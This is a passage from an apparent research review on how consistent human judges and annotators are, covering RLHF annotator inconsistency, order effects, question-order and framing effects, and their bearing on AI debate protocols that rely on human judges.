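One explanation for changed answers is that some people had no opinion. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used surveys in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people changed sides between interviews. Their 1960 answers resembled their 1956 answers about as closely as their 1958 answers did. If they had been changing their minds gradually, the 1960 answers should have resembled the 1956 answers less.

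Converse concluded that some people held a real opinion and kept it, while the rest answered as if tossing a coin, perhaps to be polite or to avoid seeming ignorant. He called these random answers non-attitudes. If 20% of people hold an opinion and 80% toss coins, 60% will give the same answer in any two interviews, whether the interviews are two years apart or four.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people rate an AI system's answers and the system learns to produce answers that rate highly. They sort annotators' responses into four types:

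- a non-attitude, where the annotator has no view but must enter a score anyway
- a constructed preference, which she puts together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind
- a measurement artifact, such as a score from someone who misread the task
- a genuine preference, which may still be only half formed

A non-attitude doesn't undermine the stochastic proofs if the person answers like a fair coin, even though the answer contains no information about the question. A constructed preference is a bigger problem for the proofs, because the odds of each answer depend on what the judge happens to be thinking about and can change with the context.

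Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some variation is harmless. They regard an annotator who chooses one answer over another in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference, which can reasonably be used for training. This is close to modelling a judge as a stochastic oracle. They object to treating a weak preference the same way as a response that reflects no preference, or one that follows surface features of the question.

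### The PRISM and PluriHarms analysis

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable responses in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI responses during conversations, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Neither dataset was designed to retest people, so the researchers used a small language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more.

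In PluriHarms, annotators were inconsistent on 240 of 673 pairs of similar prompts (35.7%). For PRISM, the paper gives conflicting figures of 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) in the main analysis and 24,138 of 43,933 (54.9%) in an appendix, at the same similarity threshold. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, which suggests that the second figure is more accurate. None of these figures are retest rates, because two similar prompts may deserve different scores.

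Next they narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 cases in which one annotator had given different scores to an identical prompt and response from the same AI model. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. One annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. She may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

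The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They read the content and judged whether anyone could plausibly have a view about it, so the classifications are interpretations rather than measurements. The cases can't show how often annotators repeated a score, because all 44 were selected for being inconsistent. The matching also did not require the earlier conversation to be the same, so some annotators may have had good reason to score the same words differently.

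In PluriHarms, no annotator saw the same prompt twice. Instead, the researchers examined seven pairs of similar prompts. They considered three pairs equivalent in meaning and expected people to score both prompts in each alike.

| Equivalent pair | Mean harm score, first version | Mean harm score, second version | Annotators whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees held by Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
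| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The second and third pairs have almost the same share of large differences. For the app, people moved up and down in nearly equal measure, so the average barely changed. For the reactor, however, the average fell by 15 points, so asking more people would not remove the difference. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and a reader could argue that ignoring a reactor's alarms differs from suppressing its automatic shutdown. On the other four pairs, where one prompt was meant to be clearly more harmful, 7.9% of responses put the two in the wrong order by more than 15 points.

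The paper's most quoted result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. For this filtering, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different score, the inconsistency ratio. They first sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, using three language models and keeping only labels that all three agreed on. For every annotator with at least five prompts in a theme, they divided the variance of her scores in that theme by the variance expected in a random selection of the same number of her scores. A ratio near 1 means that her scores on a theme varied about as much as a random selection of her scores.

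They then simulated a panel for each prompt by drawing five annotators, and counted the prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. They drew the five from all annotators, from the more consistent half (those with lower ratios), or from the less consistent half. The more consistent half scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm on average, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and mean harm score was −0.65. Discarding the less consistent annotators therefore makes the panel stricter.

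This is an important warning about filtering, but the ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat themselves. Suppose an annotator scores five prompts on one theme 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because the requests get steadily worse. Her ratio would be high even if she gave the same scores next month. An annotator who enters 90 for all five without reading them would have a ratio of 0.

The size of the effect is also less clear than the headline suggests. The filter removed half the annotators, and in the appendix, 17 prompts changed verdict when the panel came from the more consistent half, while 11 changed when it came from the less consistent half. Any panel of five will sometimes change its verdict on a close question, and the appendix doesn't compare these counts with those from removing a random half. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the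 overall mean by about half that.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain these inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with content and wording. They leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators would produce a better-trained AI system.

### What makes an answer stable

Consistency appears to depend more on the question than on the person. Self-agreement among Abercrombie and colleagues' annotators ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points with 200 items each, so the annotators were nearly interchangeable in consistency. Using their ratio, Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted an annotator's inconsistency, and that differences between themes accounted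 for more than four times as much variance as differences between annotators. Choosing more consistent judges may therefore help a debate less than avoiding questions that people answer inconsistently.

Easy questions get steadier answers, as with the fingerprint examiners. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored how alike two AI responses were on a five-point scale. When the two were identical, 46 of 48 scores were the maximum. When the same annotators saw ordinary pairs again after a long delay, in reversed order, they repeated their exact score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The average change was at most a third of a point. Changes that small would not alter a yes-or-no verdict unless the score was near the cut-off.

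Strong preferences also seem steadier than weak ones. In the ChatGPT study, participants repeated 34 of 46 choices (73.9%) when they had first called one answer much better, and 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it slightly better. With ten people and 75 comparisons, this gap could easily be chance, though it is in the expected direction. The researchers kept only the strong preferences for testing their models, but even these failed to repeat about a quarter of the time.

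Whether a question is about facts or values is a weaker guide than one might expect to how consistently a person will answer it. Abercrombie and colleagues expected annotators to be more self-consistent on social tasks, where they could draw on personal views, than on linguistic ones. Instead, annotators were most self-consistent on one linguistic task (anaphora) and one social task (offensive language), and less so on entailment and sentiment. Two researchers trained in the field then labeled each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed with each other (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47), and their labels did not predict which texts people would answer consistently. Of the 44 scores that changed in PRISM, 26 concerned greetings or factual questions and only 4 concerned openly moral or political content, but we can't calculate rates without knowing how many repeats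 of each kind there were.

The same person can be more consistent on one question about a text than on another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "disruption". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals from five weeks to ten months. Kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where episodes began, but only between 0.17 and 0.29 for their functions. The time between sessions can't explain this gap, because both figures come from the same sessions, and neither can unfamiliarity with the scheme, because the expert had invented it.

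The seven functions had names but no written definitions, whereas Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024), in *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, gave an annotator descriptions and examples of 17 news topics. When she labelled 339 articles again, her agreement with herself was 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where, as with kappa, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Explicit criteria may explain some of the difference, but sorting news by topic is also simpler than interpreting myths, and Kuzman and Ljubešić do not report the time between the two rounds. None of these researchers tested the effect of written criteria directly by giving the same people the same items with and without them.

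Criteria also matter because annotators can interpret the same word differently, and retests cannot detect this. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can repeat her own answers perfectly on a retest, even though the two are judging different qualities.

### Remembering the first answer, or learning from it

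Remembering the first answer can inflate agreement. Suppose a judge would agree with herself 74% of the time on a fresh look, but she remembers her answers to half of the items and repeats them. Her observed agreement is then 87%. Ashton found that average reliability within a session differed from average reliability over time. Of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found, most either repeated items in the same session or did not report how long the gap was.

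They cite two experiments that varied the time between a person's first and second answers. In one, on matching words between a sentence and its translation, self-agreement fell steadily as the interval grew from one week to two weeks to a month. In the other, scores became less consistent as the interval grew from minutes to days. This is why they waited two weeks. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a quicker check, with at least 20 other items between repeats and 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. With 20 repeats and a true agreement of 75%, the estimate has a standard error of almost 10 points, which is precise enough to detect someone answering at random but not to rank ordinary judges.

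Agreement can fall over time because people forget their earlier answers or because their views change. A third session helps separate the two. Once the first answers are forgotten, a judge with fixed odds should agree with herself as often after six months as after one. If agreement keeps falling, her odds are probably changing, and the stochastic oracle no longer describes her. Converse could draw his conclusion because he interviewed people three times. Most of the annotation studies have only two sessions, so they can't distinguish fixed odds from slowly changing ones.

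A changed answer may also be a better one. Suppose a judge gets 70 of 100 questions right, learns from the work, and gets 85 right on the retest by correcting 15 mistakes. Her agreement with herself is 85%, the same as for a judge who changed 15 answers at random. Where the right answers are known, checking the changes against them would distinguish the two judges. Questions of interpretation may have no known answers. Shvets's expert often gave the same functions in the same order in two sessions but started them one step earlier or later, and kappa counts every such shift as a disagreement. The shifts could reflect a more mature reading or an arbitrary choice about where a function starts.

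## Does the order of presentation change the verdict?

In the retest studies, people mostly judged the same item in the same form twice. A debate judge hears arguments in some order, may answer several questions in a row, and then moves on to another case. Psychologists, pollsters and economists have studied how each of these sequences affects people's judgments.

### Arguments for and against

The order of the arguments would not matter to a judge who followed the rules of probability. If one argument doubles the odds that a claim is true and another halves them, she ends up with the odds she started with, whichever argument she hears first.

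Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn described something different in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). In their belief-adjustment model, a judge has a current belief S between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Each argument has a strength s between 0 and 1, and she adjusts her belief when she hears it:

after a supporting argument: new S = S + β(1 − S)s

after an opposing argument: new S = S − αSs

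The numbers α and β, also between 0 and 1, stand for how easily opposing and supporting arguments move her. (The model has a separate version for estimating quantities.)

The terms S and 1 − S create a contrast effect. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that the stronger someone's belief in a claim, the further negative information lowers it and the less positive information raises it.

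Suppose α and β are both 1, the judge starts at 0.5, and she hears one supporting and one opposing argument, each with strength 0.4.

| Order | Start | After the first argument | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, then opposing | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Opposing, then supporting | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

If she accepts claims above 0.5, the two orders give opposite verdicts. Her final beliefs under the two orders differ by 0.16, which is the product of the two arguments' strengths, and this gap would be the same whatever she believed at the start. With two arguments of strength 0.1, the gap would be only 0.01.

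Order makes no difference when the arguments all support the same side. Supporting arguments of strength 0.4 and 0.2 raise the judge's confidence from 0.5 to 0.76 in either order, because each removes a fixed share of her remaining doubt.

A longer debate doesn't remove the order effect. If two equally strong debaters keep alternating, the judge's belief at the end of each round settles near 0.375 when the opponent always speaks last and near 0.625 when the supporter does. The gap between the two orders grows to 0.25, and the judge's starting belief stops affecting the result.

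When a judge revises her belief after every argument, later arguments count for more, which is called a recency effect. Hogarth and Einhorn predicted the opposite, a primacy effect, when people judge a short, simple case only once, at the end. For complex cases such as trials, they predicted recency even when people judge only at the end, because people can't hold all the evidence in mind and so update as they go.

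Experiments support the prediction about conflicting evidence. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), people gave more weight to later evidence when the evidence was mixed, and this recency effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value. Training meant to help people understand the task did not remove the effect.

Experience may not help either. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts asked tax professionals about ambiguous tax treatments. The order of presentation affected experienced professionals but not inexperienced ones, who were instead influenced by what the client wanted.

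### Jurors and judges

The prediction about complex cases has less support. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an Englishwoman wrongly convicted of murdering her two sons. Each person read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Some rated the probability of guilt after every piece, and others only after each set of four.

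When people judged the evidence piece by piece, those who read the prosecution's evidence last put the probability of guilt at 67% on average, and those who read the defence's last put it at 48%. Their verdicts also depended on the order. When people judged a whole set of evidence at a time, order made no reliable difference, although the case was complex.

In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set all at once. The averages were 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with the defence last. Qiao and Lagnado count this as no order effect. The gap could easily be chance, but with a sample this small, the true gap could be anywhere from about −4 to 15 points.

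The people who judged piece by piece seemed to combine the evidence reasonably well. Qiao and Lagnado asked them how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what they should have believed next. Their ratings at each stage were close to these predictions. Since order doesn't matter in Bayes' rule, much of the 19-point gap probably came from how strong each piece looked when they read it, though small departures from the rule could also have added up.

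The order of presentation can also affect legal professionals' judgments. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) gave summaries of six real Polish criminal cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training. Each summary had an incriminating half and an exonerating half. Participants rated the suspect's guilt from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

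| Group | How much higher the final guilt rating was when the incriminating half came last |
|---|---|
| Judges | 0.14 |
| Prosecutors | 0.12 |
| Attorneys | 0.08 |
| People without legal training | 0.21 |

The differences between groups could be due to chance. Participants did the task on their own, probably at home, so nobody could check that they read the halves in the right order. One of the researchers had also recruited the professionals through his own network. But the recency effect appeared again when psychology students judged the same cases under supervision, and when they judged slightly altered versions three weeks later.

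When participants also rated guilt after the first half, their final ratings moved further towards whatever the second half suggested, and the order effect was larger. This would be a reason not to ask a debate judge for a running verdict, but the evidence on interim judgments is mixed. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Yearsley and Pothos in which people who gave more interim judgments were less likely to abandon their initial belief. Temple Law's *Brain Lessons* describes a mock trial in which, contrary to the researchers' expectation, an early leaning did not strengthen primacy. There, 32% of jurors convicted when the evidence of guilt came first and the exonerating evidence last, and 40% convicted when the presentation was balanced.

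Some juror studies have found primacy, meaning that earlier evidence carries more weight, and others have found that order has hardly any effect. In an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues that Wojciechowski and colleagues describe, a strong prosecution case followed by a weak defence led to a guilt rating of 0.72, and the reverse order led to 0.75. Most of the recent studies point to recency, meaning that later evidence carries more weight. In one of the largest, Enescu and Kuhn sent 1,831 Swiss criminal judges a filmed mock trial with three witnesses, used every possible witness order, and found a recency effect.

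For debate, this kind of order effect violates only the requirement that the same content get the same answer, so the judge can still be a fixed oracle. The effect matters most when the judge reads a whole debate, and less when a protocol asks her one small question, because there are fewer arguments to put in order.

### One question after another

Pollsters have long known that an earlier question can change the answer to a later one. In 1948, 37% of Americans said communist reporters should be allowed into the United States. The figure was 73% among people who had first answered whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters.

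In 2002, David Moore reviewed four types of question-order effect, each illustrated by a Gallup poll that asked half the sample two questions in one order and half in the other. Wang and Busemeyer reanalysed these polls in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (2013), leaving out people who gave no clear answer.

| Questions (A / B) | Yes to A, asked first → second | Yes to B, asked first → second | Different answers to A and B (A first / B first) |
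|---|---|---|---|
| Is Clinton honest? / Is Gore? | 53.5% → 58.8% | 76.2% → 66.7% | 22.1% / 22.5% |
| Is Gingrich honest? / Is Dole? | 47.6% → 40.9% | 68.7% → 71.4% | 40.3% / 40.6% |
| Do many whites dislike blacks? / Do many blacks dislike whites? | 41.6% → 53.9% | 46.1% → 56.0% | 17.9% / 19.8% |
| Should Rose be eligible for the Hall of Fame? / Should Jackson? | 66.2% → 53.9% | 48.3% → 35.6% | 34.2% / 19.1% |

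The shares of yes answers for Clinton and Gore were closer together when each question came second, while those for Gingrich and Dole were further apart. Both racial questions got more yeses when they came second, and both questions about baseball players got fewer. The shifts range from 3 to 13 points, and their direction varies.

The last column shows a regularity that Wang and Busemeyer had predicted. They call it the QQ equality:

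p(yes to A, then no to B) + p(no to A, then yes to B) = p(yes to B, then no to A) + p(no to B, then yes to A)

In words, the share of people who say yes to one question and no to the other is the same in both orders. Order can still move people from two noes to two yeses. When Gallup asked about Gore first, the share who called both men honest rose from 49% to 56% and the share who called neither honest fell from 29% to 21%.

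Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that the brain uses quantum physics. In their model, answering a question changes a person's state of mind, and the next answer depends on the new state. Wang, Solloway and colleagues then tested the equality on 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 participants each and found strong support for it (*Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, 2014).

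This is impressive because the equality has no adjustable numbers that could be tuned to fit the data. But explaining it doesn't require quantum mathematics. Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder's *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments* answered the 2014 paper with models built on ordinary probability, in which people may repeat a choice. A simple example shows how repetition could produce the pattern. Suppose 30% of people would give different answers to the two questions if they judged each on its merits, but a fifth of those people repeat their first answer instead. Then 24% give different answers in either order, and each question's share of yeses moves towards the other's when it is asked second, as happened with Clinton and Gore.

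The equality could help a debater predict a judge, but only a little, because it limits how the answers can shift without fixing the size or direction of any shift. It also failed for the two baseball players, where the shares that should have been equal differed by 15 points. Wang and Busemeyer expected this because the pollsters had given people background information before each question, and the equality holds only if the previous question is the only thing that changes the context. In a debate, the judge usually reads new arguments before each question, so the baseball poll is the closer comparison.

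According to *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, a 2025 review, people who answer question A, then question B, then A again typically give the same answer to A both times. Asking another question in between is therefore not enough to get an independent second answer.

### When question order stops mattering

*Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) repeated two older American experiments with 25,640 people in 12 countries. In the first, from 1947, pollsters asked whether businesses and labour unions should be allowed to contribute to political campaigns. Support for business contributions rose from about 14% to 24% when people were asked about unions first, and support for union contributions fell from 23% to 16% when people were asked about businesses first. People seem to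 have thought of fairness only when they reached the second question, and then treated both sides more alike.

If that is right, the effect should appear only where people already favour one side. In the American, Canadian, Dutch and British samples, where people leaned towards unions as Americans had in 1947, support for businesses rose by about 4 to 6 points when they came second, roughly half the original shift. In the German, Norwegian and Swedish samples, where people viewed the two sides similarly, the shifts were under 3 points and could have been due to chance.

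In the other experiment, from 1979, respondents said whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. Support was 60.7% when this question came first and 48.1% when it followed a question about a likely serious defect in the baby. Support also fell reliably in 12 of the 14 newer samples, by 3 to 21 points. The exceptions were Japan and one of the two American samples. Answers to the question about a defect hardly changed with the order, probably because most people already had a firm opinion.

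Education made no difference to either effect. Some question pairs show no order effect. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, varied the order of two questions about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe in a panel of 874 Germans and found no effect.

A judge whose answer depends on the previous question is not a fixed oracle, but she may still be answering reasonably. One explanation of the abortion result is that people who have just answered about a defect assume the next question is about a woman with other reasons, and answer that question consistently. Bishop and colleagues found evidence against this: when they asked people to explain their answers about the married woman, nobody mentioned a defect. Either way, a debater who predicts the judge's answer from the question alone will be wrong by several points.

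### One case after another

The effect of one case on the judgment of the next is harder to study, because consecutive cases may really be alike. *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) examined three settings where the order of cases had little to do with their merits.

- Judges in American asylum courts were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one.
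- Loan officers in a field experiment in India were up to 8 points more likely to reject an application after an approval.
- Baseball umpires were 1.5 points less likely to call a pitch a strike if they had called the previous one a strike. This comparison is for pitches in the same location, which tracking equipment had recorded.

In all three, people alternated their decisions more than the cases justified. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue attribute this to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one outcome the other is due. They could not rule out a contrast effect, in which a strong case makes the next one look weaker. The pattern was stronger after a longer run of similar decisions, when consecutive cases were alike or close together in time, and when decision-makers were less experienced. It shrank when people had stronger incentives to be accurate. Among umpires, it more than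 doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, where the call was hardest.

Annotators show carry-over too, but not always in the same direction. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, checked three crowdsourced datasets for correlations between each annotation and the one before it. Depending on the task, a label or score could make a similar one more or less likely for the next item. The data are observational, so they can't show which annotators would have answered differently after a different item.

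Carry-over violates two requirements, because the answer depends on an earlier case and successive answers are no longer independent draws. The harm depends on how the cases are arranged. If they come in random order and the judge approves about half of them, the previous case raises her chance of a yes about as often as it lowers it, so the effect resembles occasion noise. The effect is harmful if all the raters have just judged the same case. Suppose all the raters in the caffeine example have just excluded another study. If they shift by 3.3 points, as the asylum judges did, the shift is about twenty times the gap that the stochastic protocol allows when K = 1.

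The protocol of Li and colleagues may create the worst arrangement, a long streak of verdicts for the same side, because an honest Alice may have to win thousands of runs without a loss. A judge who rules for her fifty times in a row may start to feel that Bob is due a win. This extrapolates from courts and baseball, and the final questions in different runs may be too easy or too dissimilar for it to happen. Using a different judge for each run would avoid the problem.

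### The first option or the second

A judge comparing two answers must see or hear one first. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys in which people chose between two options. When order mattered, people mostly favoured the option they heard last. This happened most when the question was hard to understand, especially among the least educated respondents, and when the options were hard to follow, for example because they were full sentences.

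These people were listening on the telephone, so their preference for the last option may not carry over to someone reading two answers side by side. Order effects are still a concern for debate, where both options may be long and the question is difficult by design. Ghafouri and colleagues include order among their consistency tests for annotators. They treat a preference that depends on order as a possible sign of satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough instead of weighing both.

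Even a small bias can decide a close debate. Suppose 55% of judges would side with an honest Alice on the merits, but her answer always comes first and a bias toward the second answer lowers her share by 6 points, to 49%. If her answer comes first in only half the comparisons, and the bias raises her share by the same 6 points when it comes second, her average is back at 55%.

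## Does the wording of a question change the answer?

The best-known framing effect comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), which asked 152 people to imagine an outbreak expected to kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people (72%) chose the first programme.

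Another group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

If 200 of the 600 are saved, the other 400 die, so both groups seem to have faced the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman later called the principle that a choice shouldn't depend on how the options are described "description invariance". Each person saw only one version, but given the 50-point gap, at least half of them would probably have answered differently if they had read the other one.

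Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life counts for a little less than the one before. In a later version of the theory, the value of x lives saved is about x^0.88. One third of 600^0.88 is only 88% of 200^0.88, so the gamble looks worse than saving 200 people for certain. For deaths, two thirds of 600^0.88 is 95% of 400^0.88, so the gamble looks slightly less bad than 400 certain deaths. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.)

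### How large the effect is

Researchers often measure such effects with Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014), the first Many Labs project, repeated 13 psychology experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. The disease problem replicated with d = 0.60. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) translates this into 64% versus 36%, a 28-point difference that is large but well short of the original 50 points.

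Other estimates are similar. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found about 0.61 on a closely related measure. DeKay and colleagues varied the subject (human lives, animals, money or crops), the numbers, the probabilities and the layout, and found an average gap of about 26 points. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis covered more than 100 studies of many kinds and found only 0.31. When he and Steiger repeated it twenty years later and corrected for unpublished results, the estimate rose to 0.52.

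The newest meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025), estimates the effect of wording on choice at d = 0.92. It covers risky choices as well as choices between sooner and later rewards, so this estimate isn't directly comparable with the others.

*Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (2025) reports a notable failure to replicate the effect. In autumn 2020, Gaines asked 1,000 Americans how their state should loosen its COVID restrictions, a choice with the same structure as the disease problem. The gap between the two wordings was only about 5 points and could have been due to chance. He compared this with 11 other estimates made during 2020, most of which were at least as large as the Many Labs result, though none matched the original. Gaines's wording may have made it easier to notice that the two versions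 were equivalent, because it offered to save 200 "of those 600 people".

Debate judges are likely to evaluate one thing, such as a study or a piece of code, and will rarely choose between gambles. Evaluating one thing is closer to attribute framing, in which the same property is described positively or negatively. People rate ground beef as better when the label says 75% lean than when it says 25% fat. Kühberger considers the evidence for attribute framing positive but thinner than for risky choices. A meta-analysis of 25 studies about food found an effect of 0.82 on people's attitudes but only 0.05 on their intentions. The effect also shrinks or disappears when people can try the product, so a judge who can inspect the evidence directly may depend less on its description.

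The effect of wording on annotators' scores is hard to separate from ordinary inconsistency. One annotator in the data Ghafouri and colleagues analysed gave a harm score of 100 to one version of the request to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other, but a single gap like that could be occasion noise. The second version's lower average score is better evidence of a framing effect.

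### Experts, stakes and reasons

Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from the effects of wording. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky asked patients, business students and physicians to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some patients die during surgery, but it gives better odds of surviving five years. Radiation was the choice of 18% of those who saw survival rates and 44% of those who saw mortality rates. The effect was no smaller among physicians than among patients. Gaines also recounts Kahneman's report that Tversky got the same result on the disease problem from public-health officials, who responded to the inconsistency with "embarrassed silence".

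Knowledge of the specific subject may reduce the effect of wording. In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (2017), Leong, McKenzie and colleagues found that describing a basketball player by the shots he made or missed had a smaller effect on basketball experts. Experts already know what a typical player achieves, so they learn less from the wording. In another of the paper's experiments, people's own ratings of their basketball knowledge made no reliable difference, but only 9% called themselves very knowledgeable. Kühberger found no consistent link between framing effects and people's thinking styles, and only a weak link with their skill with numbers.

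Higher stakes don't remove the effect either. Kühberger and colleagues varied the size of the payoffs in a gamble and whether they were real, and found the usual effect only when the payoffs were larger. With small payoffs, people took the risk whichever wording they saw. In Gaines's survey, the 134 respondents who had lost a friend, relative or colleague to COVID showed a gap of about 20 points, compared with about 6 for those who had not. The first group was too small to rule out chance, but nothing suggests that people who took the question more seriously were less affected.

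Thinking about reasons appears to help more. Kühberger reports a smaller effect in experiments that made people deliberate, and researchers have linked larger effects to time pressure. One explanation, from query theory, is that the wording determines which arguments come to mind first, and people think of more arguments on the side they start with. In the 2025 meta-analysis, changing the order reduced the effect by more than half, from 0.92 to 0.39, which is still sizeable. A debate also supplies arguments from both sides, so it could weaken framing effects in the same way. Protocols that show the judge only one final question would lose much of this benefit.

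### Does "200 will be saved" mean exactly 200?

All of this assumes the two descriptions mean the same thing. Mandel (2015) argues in *Communicating numeric quantities in context* that for many people they don't. In ordinary speech, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be. Saving at least 200 of 600 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so someone who reads the numbers this way can sensibly prefer the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second.

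Mandel tested this by asking people how they had read the number in a similar problem about a war. Of those who answered, 64% said "at least", 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". The framing effect appeared only among people who read it as "at least". When he spelled out both outcomes, for example that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, only 24% read the number as "at least" and the effect disappeared.

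In another experiment he describes, participants learned that there were only 200 vaccines, which explained the numbers. Most people then took "200 saved" to mean at most 200, and "400 die" to mean at least 400. These readings are consistent, since at most 200 survivors out of 600 means at least 400 deaths. An earlier study that gave the same reason found no framing effect.

A direct test is to put the word "exactly" into the question. Mandel found that this halved the gap in an experiment with about 38 people for each version. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, repeated the experiment with about 98 people for each version and found a strong framing effect with the word included. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had found the same in class, where he runs the problem with "exactly" each year.

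| Experiment | Chose the certain option, "saved" | Chose the certain option, "die" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, original wording | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| Mandel, original wording | 58% | 26% | 32 points |
| Mandel, "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 points |
| Simonsohn's classes, "exactly" | 63% | 25% | 38 points |

The reduction in Mandel's experiment could have been chance, as Simmons and Nelson point out. His finding about "exactly" readers is also weaker than it looks, because people reported their reading after seeing the problem instead of being assigned one, and some may have chosen a reading to fit the answer they had given. The ambiguity is real and may account for part of the effect, but the larger samples suggest it doesn't account for all of it.

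Kühberger got the same result as Mandel, and also made the effect disappear by deleting part of the risky option instead of spelling out both outcomes. The results with both outcomes spelled out are harder to interpret, because a description that mentions both lives and deaths isn't necessarily neutral. In Gaines's survey, people who read such a description chose the certain option more often than people who read either one-sided version.

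### What a choice of words tells the listener

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, object for a different reason. Two logically equivalent descriptions, each true whenever the other is, can still fail to be "information equivalent", because a listener can learn something from which one the speaker chooses. People are more likely to call a half-filled glass half empty if it started out full, so someone who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that it did.

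Leong and colleagues showed that such guesses are enough to produce a framing effect. They asked students to imagine recruiting for a college basketball team and to rate a player from 0 to 10. Students who read that he made 40% of his shots rated him 4.93 on average, and those who read that he missed 60% rated him 3.42.

The researchers then asked other students to guess what percentage of his shots a typical player makes. Those who had read "made 40%" guessed 42%, and those who had read "missed 60%" guessed 49%. The researchers gave each guess to another student as background information. These students all read that the player had made 40% and missed 60%, yet they rated him 5.50 if the guess came from someone who had read "made" and 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed". This gap is about two thirds as large as the original one, and the difference between the two gaps could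 be due to chance. The scenario also called the player's record "quite unusual", which probably strengthened the inference.

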